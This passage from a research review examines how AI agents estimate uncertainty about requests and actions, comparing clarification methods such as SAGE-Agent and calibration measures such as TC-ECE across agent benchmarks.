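UAM and the new method rank failures about equally well, so adding *u* made little difference to the ranking. Matsnev concludes that ReAct+UE does about as well too, but on ALFWorld it ranked failures better on average than the other two, so keeping old confidence scores in the record may do some harm. GPT-5.1 was an exception, with 0.85 for ReAct+UE and about 0.94 for the other two.

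Matsnev also reports that *u* is a weak predictor of failure, but this conclusion seems to come from reading the score in the wrong direction. The formulas treat a high *u* as a prediction of success. On the modified WebShop, GPT-5.1's *u*, averaged over each run, has a ROC-AUC of 0.127, so high request uncertainty usually went with failure, as it should. Reversing the score gives a ROC-AUC of 0.873.

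After the same reversal for all five models, average *u* has a mean ROC-AUC of 0.72 on the modified WebShop and 0.65 on the modified ALFWorld, compared with 0.70 and 0.68 for the last action confidence. Request uncertainty therefore ranked failures about as well as action confidence did. The WebShop figures are imprecise because some models succeeded in only a few runs. The rule about asking may also explain part of the link between *u* and failure, since an agent whose *u* stays above 0.5 has to keep asking and may never buy anything.

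The next step is to test whether *u* and *c* together predict failure better than *c* alone. Matsnev has the data to do this but doesn't report the test.

### Multiplied confidences and run length

Matsnev tried combining the step scores of a run into one score by taking their last value, average, minimum or product. The product did best on ALFWorld, with a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.96 for GPT-5.1, but this result has little to do with confidence.

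If an agent reports a confidence of 0.9 at every step, the product of its confidences is 0.59 after 5 steps and 0.04 after 30. Failed ALFWorld runs are usually longer than successful ones, so the product tends to give them lower scores even if the confidences carry no information.

Matsnev checked this by replacing GPT-5.1's confidences with random numbers, and the products still reached 0.92 to 0.94. One divided by the number of steps reached 0.96 to 0.99, better than the real confidences for all three methods. On WebShop, the products of the real confidences beat both substitutes by a few hundredths, and on REAL, run length predicted little. Run length is known only when the run ends, so the agent can't use it as a warning before acting.

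The published formula doesn't quite match these results, and Matsnev probably computed plain products instead. The formula takes the *T*-th root of the product for a run of *T* steps, which would give 0.9 for both runs in the example and remove most of the effect of length. It would also have given random numbers scores of around 0.4. The reported ECE for random numbers was 0.565, in runs with a success rate of 57.5%, which fits only if nearly all their scores were close to zero.

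### Questions about tool parameters

Another approach calculates instruction uncertainty from the agent's tools instead of relying on the model's estimate. These tools have named parameters, such as the date and cabin class of a flight, and often a list of permitted values. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) uses these lists to separate uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty in the language model's predictions.

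In SAGE-Agent, a language model writes candidate tool calls and marks any parameter it can't determine as unknown. A parameter with a value gets a certainty of 1. An unknown parameter with *n* permitted values gets 1/*n*, and one with unlimited possible values, such as free text, gets 0.0001. A call's certainty is the product of its parameters' certainties.

The agent then writes several possible questions and calculates the expected value of perfect information for each. This is how much a truthful answer would raise the probability that the agent's best call is the right one:

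$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q)=\sum_{m}\max_{c\in C_m}\pi(c)-\max_{c}\pi(c).$$

Here π(*c*) is the probability of call *c*, and *C*ₘ is the set of calls that fit the *m*-th possible answer to question *q*.

Suppose a user asks for a flight to Chicago on Friday. The city has two main airports and the tool offers three cabin classes, so there are six possible calls, each with a probability of 1/6.

| Question | Chance of the right call now | Chance after the answer | Value |
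|---|---|---|---|
| Which airport? | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Which class? | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Which airport and class? | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The agent asks about both the class and the airport. If it could ask only about the class, the answer would leave two calls with a probability of 0.5 each. A question about the airport would then have a value of 0.5. Asking about the class again would have no value, and Suri and colleagues also subtract a penalty of 0.5 for each earlier question about the same parameter. The agent stops asking when the best question's value, after the penalty, is less than a tenth of the certainty of its best call.

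With a loss of 1 for the wrong call and 0 for the right one, a question's value is how much it reduces risk. The method therefore follows the rule that an agent should ask only if the answer is worth more than the interruption. However, it treats every error alike, so booking the wrong class counts as much as flying to the wrong airport, and an answer the user doesn't care about counts as much as one they do. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues include the stakes of a decision and weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort it takes the user to answer. They criticise fixed confidence thresholds because designers have to tune them for each task.

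### How clean the separation is

In the kitchen example, if the user says "the cup", SAGE-Agent's tool call to heat it has one unknown parameter. Each of the two cups has a probability of one half, and asking is worth 0.5. If the user says "the blue cup", the parameter is known with certainty 1 and asking is worth nothing, even if the model is unsure about the metallic rim. SAGE-Agent does not measure missing knowledge, which therefore does not affect its estimate of instruction uncertainty.

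The estimate still depends on the language model to identify which parameters are unknown. If the model fills in economy class because most people fly economy, that value gets a certainty of 1 and the agent doesn't ask. Clarification ensembling has the same weakness, since a model that doesn't generate a reading can't detect the ambiguity. Conversely, the formula can favour asking the user for something the agent could look up, such as a booking number that is unknown only because the agent hasn't looked at the user's account.

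Suri and colleagues tested SAGE-Agent on ClarifyBench, their own set of requests for 92 tools that edit documents, control vehicles, trade stocks, book travel and manage files. It has 241 clear requests, 213 ambiguous ones and 198 that can't succeed as written, and a language model plays the user. Coverage is the share of tool calls with the right tool and parameters. These are the results with GPT-4o:

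| Requests | Coverage: SAGE-Agent | Coverage: best other method | Questions per task: SAGE-Agent | Questions per task: fewest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 71.7% | 68.1% | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Ambiguous | 59.7% | 55.7% | 1.39 | 2.07 |
| Infeasible | 67.3% | 65.3% | 1.26 | 2.03 |

The reduction in questions is large. Coverage on ambiguous requests rises by four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 if the two sets of results are independent. The next-best method on those requests was an ordinary agent with the parameter lists in its prompt, so the comparison shows what the calculation adds beyond the lists. With Qwen2.5 14B, SAGE-Agent again had the highest coverage and asked the fewest questions on all three kinds of request.

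SAGE-Agent still asked more than one question per clear request, where none should be necessary, and only 0.31 more per ambiguous request than per clear one. Its advantage therefore seems to come largely from asking fewer questions overall. The penalty for repeated questions is part of the reason it asks fewer. In a test on 70 requests of each kind, the penalty cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and changed coverage by less than 3%.

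### Training with the same score

Suri and colleagues also used the certainty score to train smaller models on When2Call, a dataset in which a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask a question, decline or answer directly. Training rewards the model for choosing the right kind of action. They multiply the reward for a tool call by the certainty of the call, and the reward for a question by one minus the certainty of the call it would clarify. Asking which of two cups the user means therefore earns half the reward, while asking for missing free text earns nearly all of it.

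The 3B model's accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2%, and the 7B model's from 36.7% to 62.9%. The same training without the certainty weights raised the 7B model's accuracy to 45.1%, so the weights account for roughly two thirds of its gain. Suri and colleagues report only the best of three training runs, which may make all these figures somewhat too high.

Matsnev cites this result as evidence that training can give a model calibrated uncertainty. However, the result measures the choice of action, and a model can choose well between asking and acting without being able to state its chance of failure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* similarly trains tool-using agents by rewarding questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal.

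### Finding the unclear part of a network request

A tool-using agent can also look for uncertainty within the command it writes. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to turn requests into commands for one model of Juniper network switch. For example, a request to create a new account with operator privileges becomes "set system login user", followed by the user name and "class operator". The fixed words are keywords and the user name is a parameter. The request doesn't give a name, so the command should contain a placeholder.

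The 198 test requests were written or selected to contain controlled amounts of two kinds of ambiguity. In one, the request leaves out parameter values or refers to them indirectly, as in "the port serving our core switch uplink". In the other, the task description is unclear.

Their risk estimate uses repeated samples. The model writes *K* commands for each request, and its confidence is

$$s=1-\frac{H}{\log K},$$

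where *H* is the entropy of the distinct commands. If all five samples agree, *s* is 1. If three agree and the other two differ from them and from each other, *s* is 0.41, although 60% of the samples are the same. Even before any test of calibration, then, *s* isn't a natural estimate of the probability of success.

The model got 20% to 23% of commands exactly right when it had no extra information, only the first keywords, or only the parameter values. In these conditions, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was between −0.25 and −0.40. Holding back the most uncertain commands first would make the error rate, averaged over all possible cut-offs, about 26% lower than holding back commands at random. With a template of the right command, accuracy rose to 67%, the correlation strengthened to between −0.52 and −0.59, and the improvement over a random order was 45%.

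Calibration was poor. With 30 samples, the ECE was 0.56 to 0.59 in the first three conditions and 0.27 to 0.28 with the template. The model often wrote the same wrong command every time, which can't be detected from agreement among samples. With 5 samples instead of 30, ranking and accuracy were only slightly worse, and the ECE was 0.08 to 0.10 lower except in the template condition.

To identify the source of the uncertainty, Alsamarneh and Alhussein averaged the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities separately over keywords and parameters. Entropy on the parameters correlated with the amount of missing parameter information at 0.43 to 0.54, rising to 0.85 with the template. Entropy on the keywords correlated with how unclear the description was at 0.36 to 0.54. They suggest that an agent could use this to ask the operator to supply a value when entropy is high on a parameter,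 or to rephrase the request when it is high on a keyword.

Keyword entropy can also come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Juniper and Cisco have similar features for remembering which devices connect to a port, but Juniper's keyword is "persistent-learning" and Cisco's is "sticky". An operator who uses Cisco's word for a Juniper switch knows what they want, but the model may be unsure because it doesn't know the equivalent. Rephrasing the instruction would help, and so would giving the model a manual.

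Alsamarneh and Alhussein also correlated each measure only with its matching kind of ambiguity, using requests with no ambiguity of the other kind. They don't report whether parameter entropy rises when only the description is unclear. If it does, high parameter entropy wouldn't identify a missing value.

### Coding agents and models of late 2026

A coding agent's patch can fail because the agent misunderstood the requirements or because it couldn't write the code. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) scores each stage separately, since a failed test of the final patch doesn't show which stage went wrong. It checks whether agents recover requirements that the user never stated, such as the intended function or the technical context.

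*CONTRA* (2026) looks at which questions coding agents ask. Methods that let the model decide what to ask often miss necessary questions, as GPT-5.1 did on WebShop. *CONTRA* instead collects many possible questions and tries to keep only those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions, it had the highest F1 of the methods compared for all four agents tested, including ones built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This filter resembles the way SAGE-Agent values questions, since a question has no value there if its answer would change nothing.

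Huang and colleagues tested newer models on *AM-Bench*, whose computer tasks come in versions with ambiguous or missing information. They combined GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, GLM-5.3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4 with four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and obeys all intended constraints, including any the instruction left out.

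Agents that asked for clarification received no reply. Huang and colleagues estimated how much a reply would have helped by assigning each run in which the agent asked a question the success rate of the same model and harness on the fully specified task.

| Instruction | Completed | Obeyed constraints | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
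| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

A missing goal is easy to notice, and replies to the agent's questions would nearly triple the success rate. An instruction with a missing constraint still looks complete. In one scheduling task, Huang and colleagues removed the rule against opening protected files. An agent that had never seen the rule could complete the task, report a request uncertainty of 0 and still break the rule. Better estimates of instruction uncertainty would help little in such cases, unless the agent asks before certain actions, such as opening protected files, whatever the instruction says.

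The agents seldom asked for clarification. On average across the underspecified versions, they did so in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth, NullClaw. The rate varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so how often a model asks depends heavily on the software around it. An estimate of *u* that works in one harness may need a different threshold in another.

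Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the highest success rates on fully specified tasks but the two lowest on the underspecified versions, with 17.0% and 13.6%. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest rate on the underspecified versions, 24.8%. The order stayed the same after Huang and colleagues added the estimated value of replies, so the two GPT models didn't fall behind only because they had stopped to ask. They didn't collect confidence scores, so *AM-Bench* can't show whether the newer models are better calibrated than the ones Matsnev tested.

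## Calibration over whole runs and in hand-offs between models

Most confidence scores apply to one answer or one action, but a user wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Multiplying an agent's step confidences together works only if errors at different steps are unrelated, and they often aren't, because each step builds on the ones before it.

### Why step confidences don't multiply

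Lin and colleagues use a coin flip to show that multiplying calibrated confidences for each step can give the wrong confidence for the whole run. In their example, a task succeeds only if both of its steps do. Each step succeeds half the time and the agent gives each a confidence of 50%, so it is perfectly calibrated at every step. Multiplying the two gives a 25% chance that the task succeeds. But the true chance is 50% if both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, and zero if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

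For two steps with success probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

$$P(\text{both succeed})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

The two coin cases have ρ = 1 and ρ = −1. Multiplying the steps' probabilities is always exact if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did, but calibration at each step doesn't guarantee that the agent's probabilities are these conditional ones. If an agent can retry a failed step, even the exact product isn't its chance of finishing the task, because it can still finish after a failure.

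A misread instruction can link many steps in this way. Suppose the user asks for "the cup", the robot has a 60% chance of choosing the right one, and it then needs five steps, each of which it carries out correctly 98% of the time. Its true chance of success is 0.6 × 0.98⁵, or about 54%. If a step counts as right whenever the robot does what it intended, each step has a confidence of 98%, and multiplying the five confidences gives 90%, which leaves out the risk of a misreading. If a step counts as right only when it also serves what the user wanted, each has a confidence of 59% and the product is 7%, because the risk of a misreading is counted five times.

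An agent that estimated the two risks separately could count the misreading once. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and Lin and colleagues don't test it on misread instructions. A missing fact that all five steps depend on would link them in the same way as a misread instruction.

Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors at different steps are correlated in ALFWorld, the simulated household. They counted a step as right if it didn't increase the number of steps remaining to the goal, as calculated by the simulation's built-in planner. With Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, the product of the success rates of the first 20 steps was 0.49, but the actual chance of no wrong step was 0.62. Over 50 steps, the figures were 0.14 and 0.27. The model played each game several times, so they could also compare runs of the same game, which rules out differences in difficulty between games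 as the explanation. The correlation remained but was weak (0.04) unless they used a stricter definition of a right step that required progress towards the goal (0.40).

Ordinary overconfidence can distort an agent's confidence in a whole run more than linked errors do. If an agent is 95% confident at each of four independent steps but succeeds at only 80% of them, multiplying its confidences gives an 81% chance of completing all four, while the true chance is 41%. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues had a model answer chains of four unrelated questions. The ECE was 0.16 to 0.20 per question, but rose to 0.36 to 0.53 per chain when the model's confidences were multiplied. In the one condition where errors were measurably linked, overconfidence contributed 0.47 to the discrepancy and the link about 0.05. Errors have little chance to spread between unrelated questions, so this comparison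 probably understates the effect of linked errors in an agent's work.

### Checking the estimate during a run

An agent can also state the probability that the whole task will succeed, and update it as it works. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these estimates with the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error, or TC-ECE. They pair the probability stated at each checkpoint with the final outcome of the run, then apply the usual ECE formula to all the pairs. The method requires only a success or failure label for each run, not labels for individual steps. A run of 30 steps can supply 30 pairs, but they all share one outcome, so the error bars have to come from resampling whole runs.

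Pooling checkpoints from different stages of a run can hide calibration errors. Suppose an agent states a 60% chance of success at 100 early checkpoints and 100 late ones, but 80% of the early checkpoints and 40% of the late ones belong to successful runs. The average success rate is 60%, so TC-ECE is zero, although the agent is off by 20 percentage points at both stages. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap (the mean stated probability minus the observed success rate) for different parts of the run.

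They tested four models on two tasks. In HotpotQA, an agent searches for articles and answers a question within six steps. In ALFWorld, it has up to 50 steps. A positive gap means overconfidence:

| Model | Task | Runs | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | HotpotQA | 300 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 300 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | ALFWorld | 512 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
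| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 416 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in a run, when a warning would be most useful. For Qwen2.5 32B, the pooled TC-ECE of 0.125 combined errors in opposite directions. Adjusting the model's probabilities using past outcomes reduced TC-ECE to 0.028 but barely changed its overconfidence late in a run. A correction that also accounted for the step number might fix this, though few runs last long enough to provide late examples.

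Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the four models, answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5 32B (72% against 66%) but was worse calibrated, with a TC-ECE of 0.248. Its late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints. Only the two small open models attempted the 50-step task, so the results don't show how far a stronger model's confidence would drift over a long run.

The ALFWorld agents also stated their confidence in each action. Both small models were underconfident about their actions at the start and end of the run. Qwen3.5 9B was underconfident at all 50 steps, even while it overestimated its chance of finishing the task, so raising its confidence in each action would not have corrected that overestimate.

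Being underconfident on average didn't prevent confident mistakes. In the runs where Qwen3.5 9B made an error, the first one came about a third of the way through, and the model's mean confidence in that action was 86%. In 60% of these runs, it later got back to where it had been, measured by the number of steps remaining. Only 10% of them succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder games may also produce more errors and more failures.

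### A baseline that only counts steps

Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a simple formula that predicts success from the current step number alone. The formula doesn't use final run length, which confounded Matsnev's results. Because they fitted the formula to past outcomes, it has an advantage over the model's unadjusted confidence, so the table also includes confidence relabelled from past outcomes.

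| Task and model | Predictor | TC-ECE | Brier | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 32B | Stated confidence | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Relabelled confidence | 0.028 | 0.229 | 0.588 |
| | Step number | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5 9B | Stated confidence | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Relabelled confidence | 0.008 | 0.196 | 0.549 |
| | Step number | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
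| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Relabelled confidence | <0.001 | 0.098 | 0.498 |
| | Step number | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |

On ALFWorld, the step number beat stated confidence on all three measures with both models. Successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the limit, so an agent still working at step 40 will probably fail. On HotpotQA with Qwen2.5 32B, stated confidence ranked runs slightly better than the step number did and gave slightly worse probabilities, but neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were short and similar in length, so the step number was useless for ranking them (0.495). Stated confidence ranked them better, but its TC-ECE was more than 0.2 higher than the step number's.

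Llama's relabelled confidence is also perfectly calibrated but uninformative, because relabelling changed nearly every estimate to 11%, the average success rate over all checkpoints.

Llama's original ROC-AUC of 0.293 means that higher confidence usually went with failure. Pooling the steps may explain part of this. The gaps imply that Llama's mean confidence rose from roughly 60% early on to more than 83% in the last ten steps, when most of the successful runs had already ended. Its confidence could therefore help tell successful runs from failed ones at any given step and still rank them badly when all steps are pooled. A fairer test of what stated confidence adds would compare runs at the same step, or give the formula both inputs.

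None of these tests separated the sources of uncertainty. The agent stated one probability for its action and one for the task. Lin and colleagues list identifying the source of uncertainty as an open problem in the field. An experiment could record the agent's uncertainty about the request at every checkpoint, as Matsnev's agents do, and check whether overconfidence late in a run is worse when the run began with a misread instruction.

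### Uncertainty that a reply can remove

Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a run as a sum in which the request appears only once:

$$U(\text{run})=U(\text{request})+\sum_t\bigl[U(\text{action}_t)+U(\text{reply}_t)\bigr].$$

Each term depends on everything before it, including any replies from the user or a tool. If the robot has settled on the blue cup, its later actions may add little uncertainty, even if the user wanted the white one. The sum holds for entropy, but the total isn't a probability of failure, as the earlier example of the two clean cups shows.

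They tested simpler scores, averaged over each run, on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers. They reported ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a score ranks runs. Stated confidence did best with GPT-4.1 on telecom tasks, at 0.69. It scored 0.58 with the same model on retail tasks and 0.52 with Kimi K2.5 on retail. The entropy of the agent's token probabilities scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.47 in the same three tests.

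Oh and colleagues also plotted uncertainty over the course of the runs. Successful and failed runs had similar curves, but on telecom tasks uncertainty fell more sharply near the end of the failed ones. In *Thesis Proposal*, Mao (2026) suggests that this could happen when a confident mistake produces a misleading tool result and the agent takes that result as support for its next step. The proposal is a research plan, so this mechanism is still a hypothesis.

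A plain average also ignores the purpose of each action. If one agent asks the customer which order to cancel and another guesses, the one that guesses may be more confident, but asking removes the risk of cancelling the wrong order. Oh and colleagues propose subtracting the information that a reply gives about the original request from the total uncertainty, and adding uncertainty as usual for other actions. This would require estimating how much the reply revealed, which is hard. An agent's own model also predicts users' messages poorly. On τ²-bench, the probabilities it assigned to customers' messages were very different from those assigned by the model that wrote them.

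The proposal deals with replies that reduce uncertainty, but it doesn't identify why an action was uncertain. Oh and colleagues treat this as an open problem, because high uncertainty at a step could mean either that the agent doesn't know the right action or that several actions would work. Better data would help, but only 4 of the 44 benchmarks they surveyed label every turn.

### Misreadings between models

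When one model passes a task to another, the intended task is known, so misreading can be measured directly. This is difficult when the request comes from a user. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, estimate the probability that a receiving model will interpret a message as a different task from the one intended. They distinguish this from capability risk, the probability that the model fails despite interpreting the task correctly. In their hospital example, one model interprets "prioritise urgent cases" as referring to the severity of symptoms, and another as referring to time.

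They gave 6,629 test questions from six datasets to five open models. To test understanding, they asked the receiver to choose among a description of the intended task, a description of a similar but different task, and "none of these". For example, if a question asked for a particular person or thing, the wrong description asked for a category. The receiver answered the actual question in a separate call.

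Misreading the message and answering wrongly were largely unrelated. In 56.4% of cases, the receiver understood the task but answered wrongly, while in 1.4% it chose the wrong description but still answered correctly. The cases with correct answers made up about a third of all misreadings, so some of them may be mistakes in the multiple-choice test rather than in reading the message. The misreading rate ranged from 1.7% for Qwen3.6 to 10.7% for Nemotron, but much of the difference came from Nemotron's tendency to pick the last option.

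Yang and colleagues then trained a predictor to estimate the risk of misreading before the message is sent. These are averages over the six datasets, where ROC-AUC compares messages sent to the same receiver:

| Predictor | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Each receiver's average misreading rate | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| Message and intended task, without the receiver | 0.032 | 0.729 |
| The same, corrected separately for each receiver | 0.012 | 0.728 |
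| Message, intended task and receiver | 0.010 | 0.732 |
| Trained on wrong answers instead of misreadings | 0.540 | 0.511 |

The last row is good evidence for treating the two risks separately, since a score trained to predict wrong answers ranks misreadings barely better than chance. Knowing the receiver mostly helps adjust the predicted probabilities, because correcting the general predictor for each model gives nearly the same ECE. Each receiver's average rate is even better calibrated, but it can't be used to identify which messages are risky.

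All these figures concern the risk of misreading the task, not the risk of failing it. Misreadings occurred in about 4.4% of cases, but receivers that understood the task still answered wrongly about 59% of the time. Even if every misreading led to a wrong answer, including that risk would raise the estimated chance of failure by less than two percentage points. An agent with a 40% chance of misreading "the cup" would gain much more from including it.

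The predictor clearly affected how the sender worded its messages. Another model rewrote 1,579 questions, guided by the features that the predictor associated with misreading, and a check removed rewrites that changed the task. Misreadings fell from 4.16% to 2.31%, compared with 3.85% for rewriting without this guidance. Nearly all the guided rewrites kept the question and added a line stating what kind of answer to give, which helped every receiver. Knowing which receiver it was writing to would have made almost no difference to the sender's result (2.30%).

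Guided rewriting reduced misreadings but didn't produce more correct answers than ordinary rewriting. Wrong answers fell from 59.3% to 58.3% with guidance and to 58.2% without it.

Yang and colleagues also let the sender ask the receiver a test question first, to help identify the receiving model. The sender asked only when the reply could change its choice of message by enough to justify the question. It asked in 18.2% of cases, and misreadings fell from 3.84% to 3.79%, or roughly one fewer misreading per 400 questions. This rule chose questions better than one that simply tried to identify the receiver, but even always knowing the receiver would have lowered the rate only to 3.77%.

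These experiments used single messages with a known intended task. Suppose a user wants the white cup heated, but a planner misreads the request and tells another model to heat the blue cup. The second model may understand the planner's message perfectly, so the predicted risk of misreading would be low even though the instruction is wrong.

### What usage logs can show

Logs of deployed agents cover real requests on a scale that experiments can't match. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and with its models through the public API. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, a blog post about that work, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification twice as often as people interrupt it.

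That comparison doesn't show whether the questions were necessary or why the agent asked them. A log can record when an agent asks, what the user replies, and whether the user later corrects the result. Suppose a coding agent asks which database to use. The user may have left the choice open, or the agent may have failed to check the project's settings, which name the database. The log contains the same question in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to search the project for the answer or repeat the task after showing the agent the settings.

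Logs are even less informative about questions an agent didn't ask. If it picks a database without asking and the user accepts the result, the log looks the same whether the agent knew the right choice, guessed it, or made a choice that the user hadn't checked. How often an agent asks questions also depends on the surrounding software, as it did in *AM-Bench*, so a higher rate in one product doesn't necessarily mean that its users write less clearly or that its model knows less.
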